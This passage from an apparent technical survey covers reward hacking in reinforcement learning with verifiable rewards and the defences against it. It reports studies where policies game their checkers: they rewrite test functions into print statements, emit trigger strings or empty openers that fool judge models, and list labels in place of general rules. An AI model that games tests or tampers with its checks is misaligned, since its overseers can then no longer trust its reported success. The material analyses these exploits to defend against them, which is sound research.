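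The design offers less protection against deliberate-looking exploits. A rule program rejects every "{" and every string of gibberish, so all of them go on to the verifier model. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier was in this position when the policy hacked it. The rules guarantee full reward for correct answers in standard form, so the policy gains less from an exploit by comparison, but they cannot stop the verifier model from accepting one.

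### Random and systematic errors

Egashira and colleagues call a checker's error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is actually correct. Flipping rewards by coin toss produces random errors. The probability of a systematic error also depends on something in the question or the response, such as a keyword, an output format or the distance from the right answer.

For random errors, a single number largely determines the direction of learning:

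J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

On average, a correct response earns a reward of 1 minus the false-negative rate, and a wrong one earns a reward equal to the false-positive rate. J is the difference between these two averages. The first two rows of the table use error rates from Cai and colleagues' work on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, as Gupta and Joshi report them. The third row assumes a perfect checker whose rewards are flipped 40% of the time.

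| Checker | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Average reward if correct | Average reward if wrong | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule program | 0% | 10.4% | 0.896 | 0 | 0.896 |
| LLM verifier | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.838 | 0.336 | 0.502 |
| Perfect checker, 40% flipped | 40% | 40% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

In the third case, correct answers still earn more on average. Suppose half the rollouts for each question are correct. With true rewards, the correct rollouts have an advantage of +1. If the rewards are reversed for 40% of the questions, the average advantage of correct rollouts falls to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = +0.2. The policy still moves in the right direction, but at a fifth of the speed. If 50% are reversed, J is zero and the rewards cancel out. Above 50%, J is negative and the policy learns to give wrong answers.

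Experiments roughly agree. Gupta and Joshi report that when Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the rewards flipped for 40% of questions, its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%. With correct rewards, it reached 75.85%.

That tolerance has limits. In the same work, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the questions had flipped rewards, even though J was 0.4. Errors in individual rewards can also do more harm than errors that reverse a whole group. In another study covered by the survey, reversing up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of an error-free run, but reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

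MATH-500 may also make Qwen models look too robust. Given the first 60% of each problem, the related Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The Qwen model had evidently seen many of the problems before. In a separate experiment, random rewards, for which J is zero, raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points. When *Reasoning or Memorization?* repeated the test on newly generated calculations, training with random rewards was unstable and only correct rewards gave steady improvement.

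Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments offer cleaner support because a program generated the problems. Moderate random error slowed learning but had little effect on the final result. But accepting any response that contained "python", an error the policy could trigger, reduced final accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%.

A high J early in training does not rule this out. If the policy seldom writes the trigger at first, the false-positive rate starts near zero and J starts near 1. If the policy then learns to write the trigger every time, the checker accepts every wrong response and J falls to zero. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses this problem mathematically and identifies conditions under which training raises the checker's reward but reduces correctness.

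Some systematic errors fall between these extremes. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Accuracy ended 8–10% lower than with clean data, and no higher than with rewards for format alone. The model already tended to give these wrong answers, so it earned the false rewards easily. But each question had its own wrong answer, so no single trick worked on all of them.

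The type of error matters even when the errors are random. Gupta and Joshi cite a code-generation experiment in which J was 0.3. The policy scored 20.8 with no errors, 16.0 when most errors were false negatives, and 14.6 when most were false positives. This favours answer-matching programs, whose errors are nearly all false negatives, although the difference between 16.0 and 14.6 is small.

### Tests that miss wrong code

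A test suite covers only some of the inputs a program might receive. Suppose a function should return the larger of two numbers and the tests use the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 5). A function that always returns the second number passes both. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes two more ways a checker can reward incorrect code: running only the tests the policy can see, and accepting printed output as proof of correctness. The paper proposes attacking the checker with many unusual inputs before training starts.

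Gaps in test suites are common. According to Gupta and Joshi, expanding the tests in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, 80-fold lowered models' pass rates by up to 19.3–28.9%. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software repairs, a program that repeatedly tried to cheat found a repair that passed the tests but was known to be incorrect. Writing new tests is not a simple solution, because 61.9% of those written by language models were defective and rejected the correct repair.

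Weak tests don't always lead to reward hacking. One of the surveyed studies trained a policy on the original tests from MBPP, a set of short programming problems. The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but hardly affected accuracy on held-out problems, and the amount of false reward did not grow over 800 steps. Perhaps each weak suite missed different errors, so the policy found no exploit that worked across many tasks. It might still find one with a longer run, or a stronger policy might.

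### Checkers that measure a substitute

Some checkers work as designed but test something easier than the real task. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studied problems in which a model sees labelled examples and must write a logical rule that explains them. The checker tested only whether the rule gave each example the right label, so models could list the examples and their labels instead of finding a general rule.

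Suppose trains 1 and 4 go east because each has a red carriage. "A train with a red carriage goes east" and "trains 1 and 4 go east" both label the examples correctly. To tell these rules apart, the researchers changed the problem without changing its logic, much like renaming train 1 as train 7. After such a change, only the red-carriage rule still labels every train correctly.

They found the shortcut in GPT-5 and Olmo3, reasoning models trained with verifiable rewards, but not in GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Ministral, which were not trained this way. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison alone can't establish that the rewards were responsible. The researchers therefore trained models with each checker. Models trained with the original checker learned the shortcut, hacking a fixed program that had no bug in its code, and the stricter checker eliminated it. Gupta and Joshi add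 that the original checker's scores began to diverge from the true reward at about step 250.

Checking final answers can also be a proxy, if the designer wants sound reasoning. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) used Claude to check 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of the responses with correct answers. In *Cliff* (2026), a teacher model that read the reasoning agreed with the answer checker 85% to 90% of the time, but rejected some of the responses that the checker accepted. Both results depend on a language model's judgement, so some of the apparent flaws may be the judge's errors.

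Rewarding only the final answer does not necessarily make reasoning worse. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) trained a model on the hardest level of MATH and measured reasoning quality in two ways. One score rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and the other from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose from 0.11 to 0.56. The paper suggests that reasoning improves when a model needs it to solve the problems. On easier tasks, a model may get the reward without it.

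### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Proof checkers such as Lean seem to offer the strongest guarantee. Lean verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language, so a policy can't get an invalid step accepted by making it sound convincing. But Lean only establishes that the proof proves the formal statement. A person or a language model has to translate the original problem into that statement, and may do it badly.

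For example, a translation might ask for a proof about every number that is both greater than 5 and less than 3. No such number exists, so the statement is true whatever it claims about those numbers. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five Lean benchmarks that reported 4,833 flaws and proved 398 of them mechanically. Some were empty statements of this kind or loopholes in the surrounding software, which raised scores, while others were unprovable statements, which lowered them.

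The audit counted defects in benchmarks but did not train a policy to exploit them. Imperfect translation may also do little harm. In one training method, a language model translated answers into Lean, and another step then tried to prove them. Only 84.5% of the answers that passed were correct, but policies trained this way matched those trained on the true answers, with one model averaging 35.40 compared with 35.56 for true answers.

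### Test software that the policy can change

A policy that writes and runs code may be able to alter the program that scores it, which is called reward tampering. Better tests don't prevent this if the policy can replace them. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models on LeetCode problems and allowed them to rewrite the test function, but did not tell them to do so. A response earned 0.5 points if its code compiled and another 3 if it passed every test.

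The models tried to rewrite the tests from the first steps, but their own solutions initially failed the new tests. After about 10 steps, they mostly went back to trying to solve the problems, which were medium or hard and usually too difficult for them. After about 25 steps, they returned to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail. The same sequence occurred in five runs with each model. By the end of training, one model, Phi-4-mini, tampered in 99.9% of its test responses and solved only 1.2% of the problems when it had no access to the tests.

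The models eventually returned to tampering because they rarely earned reward by solving problems honestly. Given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them properly, although the weaker Llama-3.2-3B still returned to tampering. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, tampering took over sooner, and stricter limits sped this up further.

Wu and Tang describe this as a stress test and note that production systems do not usually give policies such access. Developers who know about the permission can easily remove it. Models also do not always learn to tamper when they can. Gupta and Joshi report that in another environment with alterable tests, only two of eight models learned to hack when reinforcement learning was their only training on the task.

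### The claim that verification eliminates hacking

Some accounts present verifiable rewards as a complete solution to reward hacking. The RLHF Book lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models* states that mathematics and code avoid the reward hacking problems of RLHF. Gupta and Joshi quote a similar claim from a survey by Srivastava and Aggarwal, who reason that a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

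Compilers and proof checkers are mostly reliable, but a policy can collect an undeserved reward even when they work perfectly. The reward also depends on the tests, the formal statement, the property that the checker measures and the permissions of the surrounding software, and a policy can exploit a flaw in any of these. The logic and LeetCode experiments show that policies do this during training, not just that an auditor can.

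Verifiable rewards resist exploitation better when fewer false positives are within the policy's reach, so the same kind of reward can be robust in one task and fragile in another. An answer key for integer problems accepts almost no wrong output that a policy could learn to reuse across many questions. But on every problem, a label checker accepts a list of labels, and an editable test function accepts a print statement. Using a fixed program often reduces the number of reachable false positives, but it doesn't guarantee that none remain.

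## Stronger reward models and limits on optimisation

When no fixed program can score the outputs, developers need a neural reward that is harder to exploit. They can improve the scorer or limit how far the policy optimises against it.

### Retraining a judge on empty responses

After their training run collapsed into empty openers, Zhao and colleagues trained new judges, called Master-RMs, to reject such responses. They started with the 160,000 graded responses that Su and colleagues had used for their judge. They sampled 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a solution to each, kept only the first sentence and labelled it wrong. A typical sentence only states what the solution needs to find. None of these sentences matched any of the ten strings in the researchers' test.

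The table compares three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The false-positive rates cover the ten strings on five datasets, and VerifyBench-Hard tests accuracy on difficult real answers.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest single rate | Kappa with human verdicts | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 | 80.2% |
| 160,000 graded responses | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 | 82.5% |
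| With 20,000 truncated responses added | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 | 84.4% |

Training on the ordinary graded responses stopped the judge from accepting most of the bad answers, and adding the truncated ones removed most of the remaining errors without making it reject more good answers. The fix takes little effort, but Zhao and colleagues tested it only on fixed strings and did not train a policy against a Master-RM. They also note that misleading cues could come at the end of a solution, for example as a claim to have checked the work, while their 20,000 truncated examples contain only beginnings.

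Patching one flaw in a judge may leave others for the policy to exploit. Masking a single pattern with a rule did little to delay exploitation. Li and colleagues tested a broader patch by fine-tuning their judge on many strings that a search had found, then repeating their GRPO runs. According to Gupta and Joshi, the average number of false positives in a MATH run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight earlier collapses on MATH and GSM8K happened again. But a new search found strings that the retrained judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

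The patch left flaws, but the policy did not reach them within 8,000 rollouts. Suppose the policy writes one of the new strings once in 10,000 responses and the judge accepts it 31% of the time. Over 8,000 rollouts, the judge would reward the string 0.25 times on average. Over five million, it would reward the string about 155 times, even if the policy never wrote it more often. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a broad patch delays exploitation, but weak evidence about what happens in long runs.

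### Editing the reward head

HARVE, the method that Liu and colleagues tested on their pairs of sound and flawed answers, repairs a scalar reward model without retraining it. The model's score is the dot product of two vectors: the reward head w and the network's final internal vector h for the text. For each of the three or four flaws that fool the model most, the researchers collect the pairs in which the flawed answer scores higher. They average the difference between the two internal vectors to get a direction for that flaw, then subtract from w the part that lies along these directions:

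w_new = w − αPw

Here P projects a vector onto the space that the directions span, and α sets the strength of the edit.

In an invented two-dimensional example, the reward head w is (2, 1). A sound answer at (1.0, 0.2) scores 2.2, and an overconfident one at (0.7, 1.0) scores 2.4. Subtracting the sound answer from the overconfident one gives the flaw's direction, (−0.3, 0.8). With α = 1, the new head is about (2.08, 0.78) and both answers score about 2.24. With α = 1.25, the sound answer scores about 2.25 and the overconfident one about 2.20.

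An α of 1 therefore only stops the flaw from affecting the reward, which may be why the researchers chose values between 1.10 and 2.50 when tuning all eight models. At those strengths, the reward model penalises whatever lies along the direction. A policy might then earn reward by overdoing the opposite, such as by adding needless caveats, though nobody has looked for this.

The share of pairs in which the sound answer won rose by 15 to 36 percentage points on the targeted flaws, depending on the model. Fine-tuning on the same pairs mixed with general preference data helped less. The paper's text reports that the other patterns improved for all eight models too, but its results show a decline for three. Four models got worse on polished answers that hide mistakes, including InternLM2-20B, which fell from 88.1% to 83.4%. These declines are small compared with the gains, but they show that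 fixing one flaw can weaken a model's defence against another.

HARVE needs a few dozen labelled pairs and access to the model's internal vectors, so it does not work on closed models or on judges that write out a verdict. Liu and colleagues did not use any edited model as a reward in training.

### Updating the scorer while the policy trains

A one-time repair covers only the flaws developers know about beforehand. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) instead updates the scorer at every training step. The scorer, VerifyRM, is a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier that reads the question, the reference answer and the response. After each GRPO update of the policy, the method takes one rollout that a rule-based checker accepts, and an assistant model rewrites it to reach a wrong answer. It then trains the scorer to give the correct version the higher score, using the same loss as a preference-based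 reward model.

This procedure relies on the checker's high precision. On a mathematics test, 96% of the answers it accepted were correct, although it accepted only 63% of the correct answers. The low recall matters little because the method needs just one reliable example per question.

The researchers trained two small policies on 10,000 problems for ten passes. Each pass used 16 rollouts per problem, for a total of 1.6 million rollouts per run. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

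| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.9 | 38.5 |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| VerifyRM, fixed | 38.9 | 24.8 |
| VerifyRM, updated at each step | 58.0 | 42.7 |

With the fixed scorer, the Qwen policy's reward jumped to nearly 1.0 around step 120 and its accuracy collapsed. The scorer, VerifyRM, is a discriminative verifier, and giving a direct verdict did not protect it. With an updated scorer, the reward stayed near 0.5 and the policy's accuracy kept rising. The scorer's own accuracy on a fixed test set stayed within half a point of 89.7% through the updates, so a developer who looked only at that figure could not have told the exploitable scorer from the safe one.

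The updated scorer beat the rule-based checker by only about half a point, and the method still needs that checker. The scorer's advantage would have to come from tasks where rules recognise some correct answers but miss many. The method may also be weakest on hard problems. If the checker accepts none of a question's 16 rollouts, the method has no correct example and skips the scorer's update, even though exploits gain the most reward on these questions.

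*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to text with no single right answer. It trains a second language model, the critic, to name the claim in a response most likely to be false, or the test most likely to break a program. An external validator then checks the claim or runs the test. The policy earns the reward if its response passes, and the critic earns it if the response fails, so the critic has to keep finding new weaknesses as the policy improves.

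In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote eight-sentence biographies, and the validator compared claims with Wikipedia. Training with the critic raised the share of correct claims from 65.3% to 88.9% and took 77,000 validator calls. Checking every claim took 439,000 calls and gave 86.7%. Training on a fixed preference-based reward model gave 72.3%.

The researchers also froze the critic in a run with the smaller Qwen3-4B. Accuracy was slightly higher than with the trained critic, 82.5% against 81.7%, but only because the policy made fewer claims. Its biographies contained an average of 17.8 correct facts, compared with 19.6 for the starting model and 21.6 after training with the trained critic. In a coding experiment, the frozen critic's tests exposed real errors 42.3% of the time at first and 33.9% later. The final HumanEval scores differed little, 92.1% against 93.3%, or about two of the benchmark's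 164 problems.

When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, accuracy fell below the starting model's. The critic only selects what to check, so the method depends on the validator being right. The biography experiment can't reveal errors in the validator, because the same tool supplied both the training reward and the final score. Both methods therefore need a trusted check, which developers training on fiction or advice usually lack.

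### Ensembles and shared errors

An ensemble of reward models needs no trusted check. Developers train several models, score each response with all of them, and use the average or the lowest score. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles beat single models, particularly when the members were pretrained separately and not just fine-tuned separately. But the policy still learned some exploits, because every member made the same kind of error.

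Averaging an ensemble's scores reduces only the errors that its members don't share. Suppose each member's score is the true quality plus an error shared by all members and an independent error of its own, both with a standard deviation of 1. One member's total error has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. Averaging four members reduces it to √(1 + 1/4), or 1.12, and adding more can't bring it below 1. Using the lowest score doesn't help either if all the members overrate the same response.

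*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) adds that a shared error doesn't matter if it raises the scores of all responses to a prompt by the same amount, because their ranking stays the same. But if all members overrate responses with a certain feature, such as length, the policy can still exploit it. Real judges seem to share many errors. Gupta and Joshi cite an analysis in which nine leading models provided about as much information as two independent votes.

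An ensemble has also failed during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that trains a policy on language models' evaluations of its solutions, without known answers. Using several evaluators instead of one made the reward smoother, but the same collapse occurred late in training, with the ensemble's reward still rising as accuracy on GSM8K fell.

Ensembles multiply the compute needed for scoring, so researchers have looked for versions that need less, which *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews. One version gives a single network several reward heads. Another gives each member its own small set of added weights (LoRA), and resists hacking better. A third averages the weights of several trained reward models into one network, which takes no more compute to run than a single model and is more reliable on unfamiliar text. Weight averaging can't be expected to remove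 a preference that all the original models learned from the same data.

### The price a KL penalty sets

The usual limit on optimisation is the KL penalty, which reduces the net reward from exploits that move the policy away from the reference model. If a policy collapses onto a single response that the reference model would generate with probability p, the KL divergence is ln(1/p), and a penalty with coefficient β subtracts β ln(1/p) from the reward.

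Zhao and colleagues' failed run used a penalty coefficient, β, of 0.01. Suppose an empty opener earned 0.3 more than an honest attempt, and let p be the probability that the original model would write this response. A penalty on the whole response would outweigh the gain only if ln(1/p) exceeded 30, which means the original model would write it less than once in about ten trillion attempts. Raising β to 0.1 would block any such exploit with p below 5%. But the penalty applies to improvements as well as exploits, so it would also discourage useful changes of the same size. Hong and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001, which had no visible effect on the collapse with the fixed scorer.

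### When errors have heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that even a very strict KL limit is not enough when the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a score above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Extreme scores are rare under such a reward, but not rare enough to offset their size.

Suppose a base policy's responses score above x with probability 1/x², for every x ≥ 1. The mean score is 2, and responses above a threshold t average 2t. The table shows two policies that write these extreme responses a little more often and otherwise behave like the base policy.

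| Threshold t | Base probability of exceeding t | New probability | Rise in mean score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | About 20 | 0.082 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.001% | About 20 | 0.00015 |

The gain stays the same while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. Almost all the responses are unchanged, so the true reward hardly moves unless the extreme responses happen to be extremely good. If the probability of exceeding x were e^(−x), the same gain would require a KL divergence of about 17.

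The theorem requires the proxy reward to be heavy-tailed with a finite mean under the base policy. It doesn't require the scorer's errors to be independent of true quality. It shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them, because it can't reinforce a one-in-a-trillion response that the policy never samples. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if true quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets the best policy reach any level of true reward. They concede that independence doesn't seem to hold in practice, and Gao and colleagues' falling curves also suggest that it doesn't.

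Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models meet the main condition by examining two, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, though the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for high-scoring token sequences. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have raised the mean reward by less than 0.03, a very small gain for a KL divergence of about 13.

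Bounded scores, such as 0-or-1 judge outputs, rubric rewards between 0 and 1, and BERTScore, can't meet the condition. For any score between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the rise in the mean to √(KL/2), so a KL divergence of 0.00015 could raise it by less than 0.01. Exploiting a bounded score for a large gain therefore requires a much larger KL divergence, which a weak penalty allows. In Zhao and colleagues' run, the judge gave only 0 or 1, but the policy still collapsed, at a large KL divergence.

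### Capping and reshaping scores

Developers can bound a reward score that would otherwise have no limit. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) replaces a response's score with the Bradley–Terry probability that it beats a reference response, averaged over several references. This probability is a sigmoid function of the difference between the two scores, so it changes fastest where they are equal and flattens as it approaches 1.

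Suppose four rollouts score 1, 4, 8 and 20, and the last is an exploit. The table shows their GRPO advantages when the scores are left unchanged, capped at 8, or passed through the sigmoid with a single reference score of 2.

| Raw score | No change | Capped at 8 | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | −1.44 | −1.71 |
| 4 | −0.59 | −0.42 | +0.31 |
| 8 | −0.03 | +0.93 | +0.70 |
| 20 (exploit) | +1.63 | +0.93 | +0.70 |

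Without a cap, only the exploit has a positive advantage, so the update discourages even the good response that scored 8. Either form of shaping gives both the same reward, so the policy no longer gains by going from 8 to 20. It still gains by exploiting the scorer, because the exploit is rewarded as much as a good answer.

GRPO can also undo the sigmoid's effect. If the four raw scores are 8, 8, 8 and 20, the sigmoid turns them into 0.9975 three times and almost exactly 1. GRPO then divides by the tiny standard deviation, which gives the exploit that scored 20 an advantage of +1.73, the same as without shaping. A hard cap makes all four rewards equal, so every advantage is zero. Developers who combine a sigmoid with GRPO would have to round the shaped scores or stop dividing by the standard deviation.

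The bound must also apply to each response's reward. Kwa and colleagues note that bounding only the average reward leaves a heavy-tailed scorer open to the same exploit. A cap also doesn't help when a judge gives the response "Thought process:" a 1, because 1 is already the highest score.

### Stopping early

Early stopping requires nothing extra and can work well if developers know when to stop. In Hong and colleagues' run with the fixed scorer, accuracy on MATH-500 was about 58% just before the collapse. The run with continual updates finished at 58.05%, so stopping the first run at that point would have nearly matched the more complicated method on this benchmark.

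However, no fixed number of training steps is safe. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier failed more than twice as early on one training set as on another. Developers need a separate estimate of the true reward to decide when to stop training.

Developers who have a trusted but expensive scorer can instead use it for some training steps. Gupta and Joshi describe how Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty arithmetic checker with an exact one. Using the exact checker every tenth step was enough if the fault would have made accuracy level off. If the fault would have caused a collapse, they needed the exact checker every second step, and the policy still kept writing the trigger word.

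### How long the repairs have lasted in training

The repairs have faced very different amounts of optimisation.

| Repair | Tested on | Responses per training run |
|---|---|---|
| Master-RM | Ten empty strings, five datasets | No training run |
| HARVE | 967 answer pairs and a public benchmark | No training run |
| Judge retrained on discovered strings | MATH and GSM8K, ten runs each | 8,000 |
| RLAC (8B biographies) | Eight-sentence biographies | About 19,200 |
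| Cooper | Mathematics, two policies | 1.6 million |

The RLAC figure is calculated from its 76,800 validator calls, at four per biography. Huang and colleagues' verifier looked sound for about 3.7 million rollouts before the policy hacked it, more than twice as many as the longest of these tests used. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on a single task or a few models. Their count leaves out Cooper and RLAC, but none of these nine studies tested a repaired judge on open-ended writing over millions of rollouts.

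## Format, length and correctness terms added to the reward

Developers can add simple rules to the reward instead of repairing a neural scorer. A program checks a property of each response, such as its layout, length or final answer, and adjusts the score. These rules take almost no compute to run, and persuasive wording doesn't affect them, but they cover only what a program can check.

### Adding a format term or using it as a gate

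A format term rewards a response for using the required output structure. A program may check that the reasoning and the answer are inside the right tags, that it can parse the answer field (as a number, for example), or that a report has all its required sections.

In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) included several format checks in the reward when training on GSM8K. A correct answer earned 2.0 points. The required tags, a numeric answer and the expected structure earned 0.5 points each, and a non-empty reasoning block and answer block earned 0.1 each. A wrong answer in perfect format earned 1.7 of the 3.7 available points. The seven-billion-parameter model finished with the highest reward, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model was the most accurate. The format points are a likely reason, since the smaller model seldom produced well-formed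 reasoning tags in their coding experiments.

Developers can combine a format check with a neural reward in two ways. If N is the neural reward and F is 1 for a well-formed response and 0 otherwise, the two versions are:

Added: R = N + wF

Gated: R = N × F

The table shows both for a judge that outputs 0 or 1, with a weight w of 0.2 and a check that looks only for answer tags.

| Response | Judge | Format check | Added | Gated |
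|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer in tags | 1 | Pass | 1.2 | 1 |
| Correct answer without tags | 1 | Fail | 1.0 | 0 |
| Bare "{" that the judge accepts | 1 | Fail | 1.0 | 0 |
| "{" in tags that the judge accepts | 1 | Pass | 1.2 | 1 |
| Wrong number in tags that the judge rejects | 0 | Pass | 0.2 | 0 |

A format term added to the reward stops a malformed exploit only if the term's weight exceeds the extra reward the exploit gets over honest answers. Suppose a policy always answers in the right format and solves 60% of its questions, while the judge accepts a bare "{" 90% of the time. Without the format term, honest answers earn 0.6 on average and the exploit earns 0.9, so the weight would have to be above 0.3. A format gate, which gives malformed output no reward, blocks the bare "{" completely.

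Neither version helps once the policy puts the exploit inside the tags. A stricter check that requires a number in the answer field would block "{", gibberish and "Thought process:" there. This would help because judges that have the reference answer are usually much better at rejecting a wrong number than an empty response. But the check doesn't test whether the number is correct, and it doesn't cover anything outside the answer field, so it would miss padding, self-praise and unsupported confident claims. Those are the more likely exploits when a rubric judge or a preference-based reward model supplies the score.

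The gate can also make rewards rare early in training. If a policy uses the format in 5% of its responses and a fifth of those are correct, only 1% of its rollouts receive any reward, and about 92% of groups of eight rollouts receive none. An added term gives such a policy more to learn from. Supervised fine-tuning on correctly formatted examples before reinforcement learning avoids the problem.

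### When every answer in a group is wrong

A format term with a small weight can still have a large effect on the update, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong and four are well formed. With a weight of 0.1, the four well-formed answers earn 0.1 and the others earn 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1. With a weight of 0.01, the mean and standard deviation both fall to 0.005, and the advantages stay the same. In both cases, the update is as strong as if half the answers had been correct.

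The table compares this group with another that has one correct, well-formed answer, three wrong but well-formed answers and four malformed answers.

| Group | Response | Advantage, weight 0.1 | Advantage, weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | Well formed | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| All wrong | Malformed | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| One correct | Correct | +2.62 | +2.65 |
| One correct | Wrong, well formed | −0.21 | −0.36 |
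| One correct | Wrong, malformed | −0.50 | −0.39 |

One correct answer in a group is enough to make the weight matter again, but on hard problems, groups without one are common. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, measured the share of prompts on which every sampled answer failed a rule-based check. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it was 45.6% on MATH and 82.9% on DAPO-MATH, a harder set. One pass of GRPO training lowered these shares only to 39.9% and 78.2%. If a format term were added, format alone would determine the update for any of these prompts on which some rollouts were well formed and others were not.

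Many implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this hardly changes the result. With a constant of 0.0001, a weight of 0.01 still gives an advantage of 0.98. Developers could instead normalise each term separately before weighting and adding them, as one team did when training a model to play film characters. The format advantage in the all-wrong group would then be 0.1 or 0.01, as long as they don't normalise the sum again.

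A format term can also outweigh a graded reward such as BERTScore. Suppose the BERTScores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.02, and half the responses, regardless of their BERTScore, earn a format bonus of 0.1. The bonus then raises the advantage of well-formed responses by about 1.9 relative to malformed ones, while a 0.02 difference in BERTScore changes the advantage by only about 0.4. Once every response is well formed, the bonus cancels out and the same 0.02 difference changes the advantage by 1.0. The format term therefore delays the pressure to exploit BERTScore's errors without reducing it.

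Some reward for good formatting is useful because a checker can't credit an answer it can't find. But when every answer in a group is wrong, nothing rewards the policy for working on the problem. A forum post describes an extreme case. The author trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 GSM8K problems and rewarded only the use of answer tags. Over 100 steps, the share of responses in the right format rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. Most of the drop in accuracy had occurred by step 20. When the author gave accuracy a weight of 0.7 and format a weight of 0.3, format compliance rose from 0.390 to 0.838 and accuracy from 0.258 to 0.325.

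The author ran each version once and tested it on only 50 problems, so the modest gain in the combined run could be due to chance. The collapse in the format-only run is much larger, but it happened in a very small model and may not occur in stronger ones.

### Rewarding structure, length and accuracy

A reward for the structure of an argument goes further than a format term, but it usually needs a neural network to recognise that structure. Kim and Yang (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a small classifier to label each sentence of a model's reasoning with its role, such as claim, evidence, backing or self-checking. Fixed rules then turn the labels into a score:

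TRACE = 0.7 × V + 0.3 × C

V is the average validity of the individual sentences, which is 1 for a plain claim and lower for a hedged one. C measures the transitions between sentences:

C = ½ × ((good transitions − bad transitions) / all transitions + 1)

Moving from a claim to its backing is a good transition, while repeated self-checking is a bad one. Across 273 combinations of model and benchmark, the average score correlated with accuracy at 0.74.

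The score was unsafe to optimise despite that correlation. In preliminary experiments, Kim and Yang tried three rewards, and each gave a different result.

| Reward | What the policy did |
|---|---|
| Structure alone | Shortened its reasoning to one claim with minimal evidence and no hedging |
| Structure and length | Wrote long, well-structured reasoning that was factually irrelevant |
| Structure, length and accuracy | Showed much less of either behaviour |

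The formula explains the first result. V and C are both averages, so long reasoning scores no higher than short reasoning. A claim followed by one sentence of backing has a V of 1 and a C of 1, a perfect score. The best of the seven tested models averaged 0.751 on GSM8K.

The length term reduced the advantage of such short answers by rewarding longer reasoning, using the formula (2/π) × arctan(0.2 × number of sentences). Two sentences score 0.24, 30 score 0.89 and 100 score 0.97, so adding sentences beyond a few dozen gains little. But the term only counts sentences, so the policy could fill them with anything that had the right structure.

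The accuracy term added 2 points for a correct answer. The structure and length terms together always add less than 2, so every correct response scores higher than every wrong one in the same group. But in groups with no correct answer, the policy can still increase its reward by writing well-structured nonsense. Such groups were probably uncommon in these experiments, because the starting model already solved 74.75% of GSM8K test problems. A harder dataset would better test whether the accuracy term prevents the hack.

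In the main experiment, training on accuracy and length raised the GSM8K score to 77.86%, and adding the structure score raised it to 84.69%. A neural reward that failed when used alone may therefore still be useful alongside a correctness check. The three preliminary results are weaker evidence because Kim and Yang give no scores or hacking rates for them.

### Penalties for length

Developers can penalise length when a policy gains reward by saying more. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to list the emotions a person showed in a video. The reward compared the list with human labels, using emotion wheels (charts of related emotions) to match words with similar meanings. Synonyms did not affect the score, and each additional word was another chance to match a label, so the policy wrote long lists of emotion words.

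The researchers tried multiplying the reward by one of three penalties, which apply only when the number of words in the policy's list (a) is larger than the number of human labels (y). The middle columns show how much of the reward remains when there are three labels.

| Penalty | Six words | Twelve words | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
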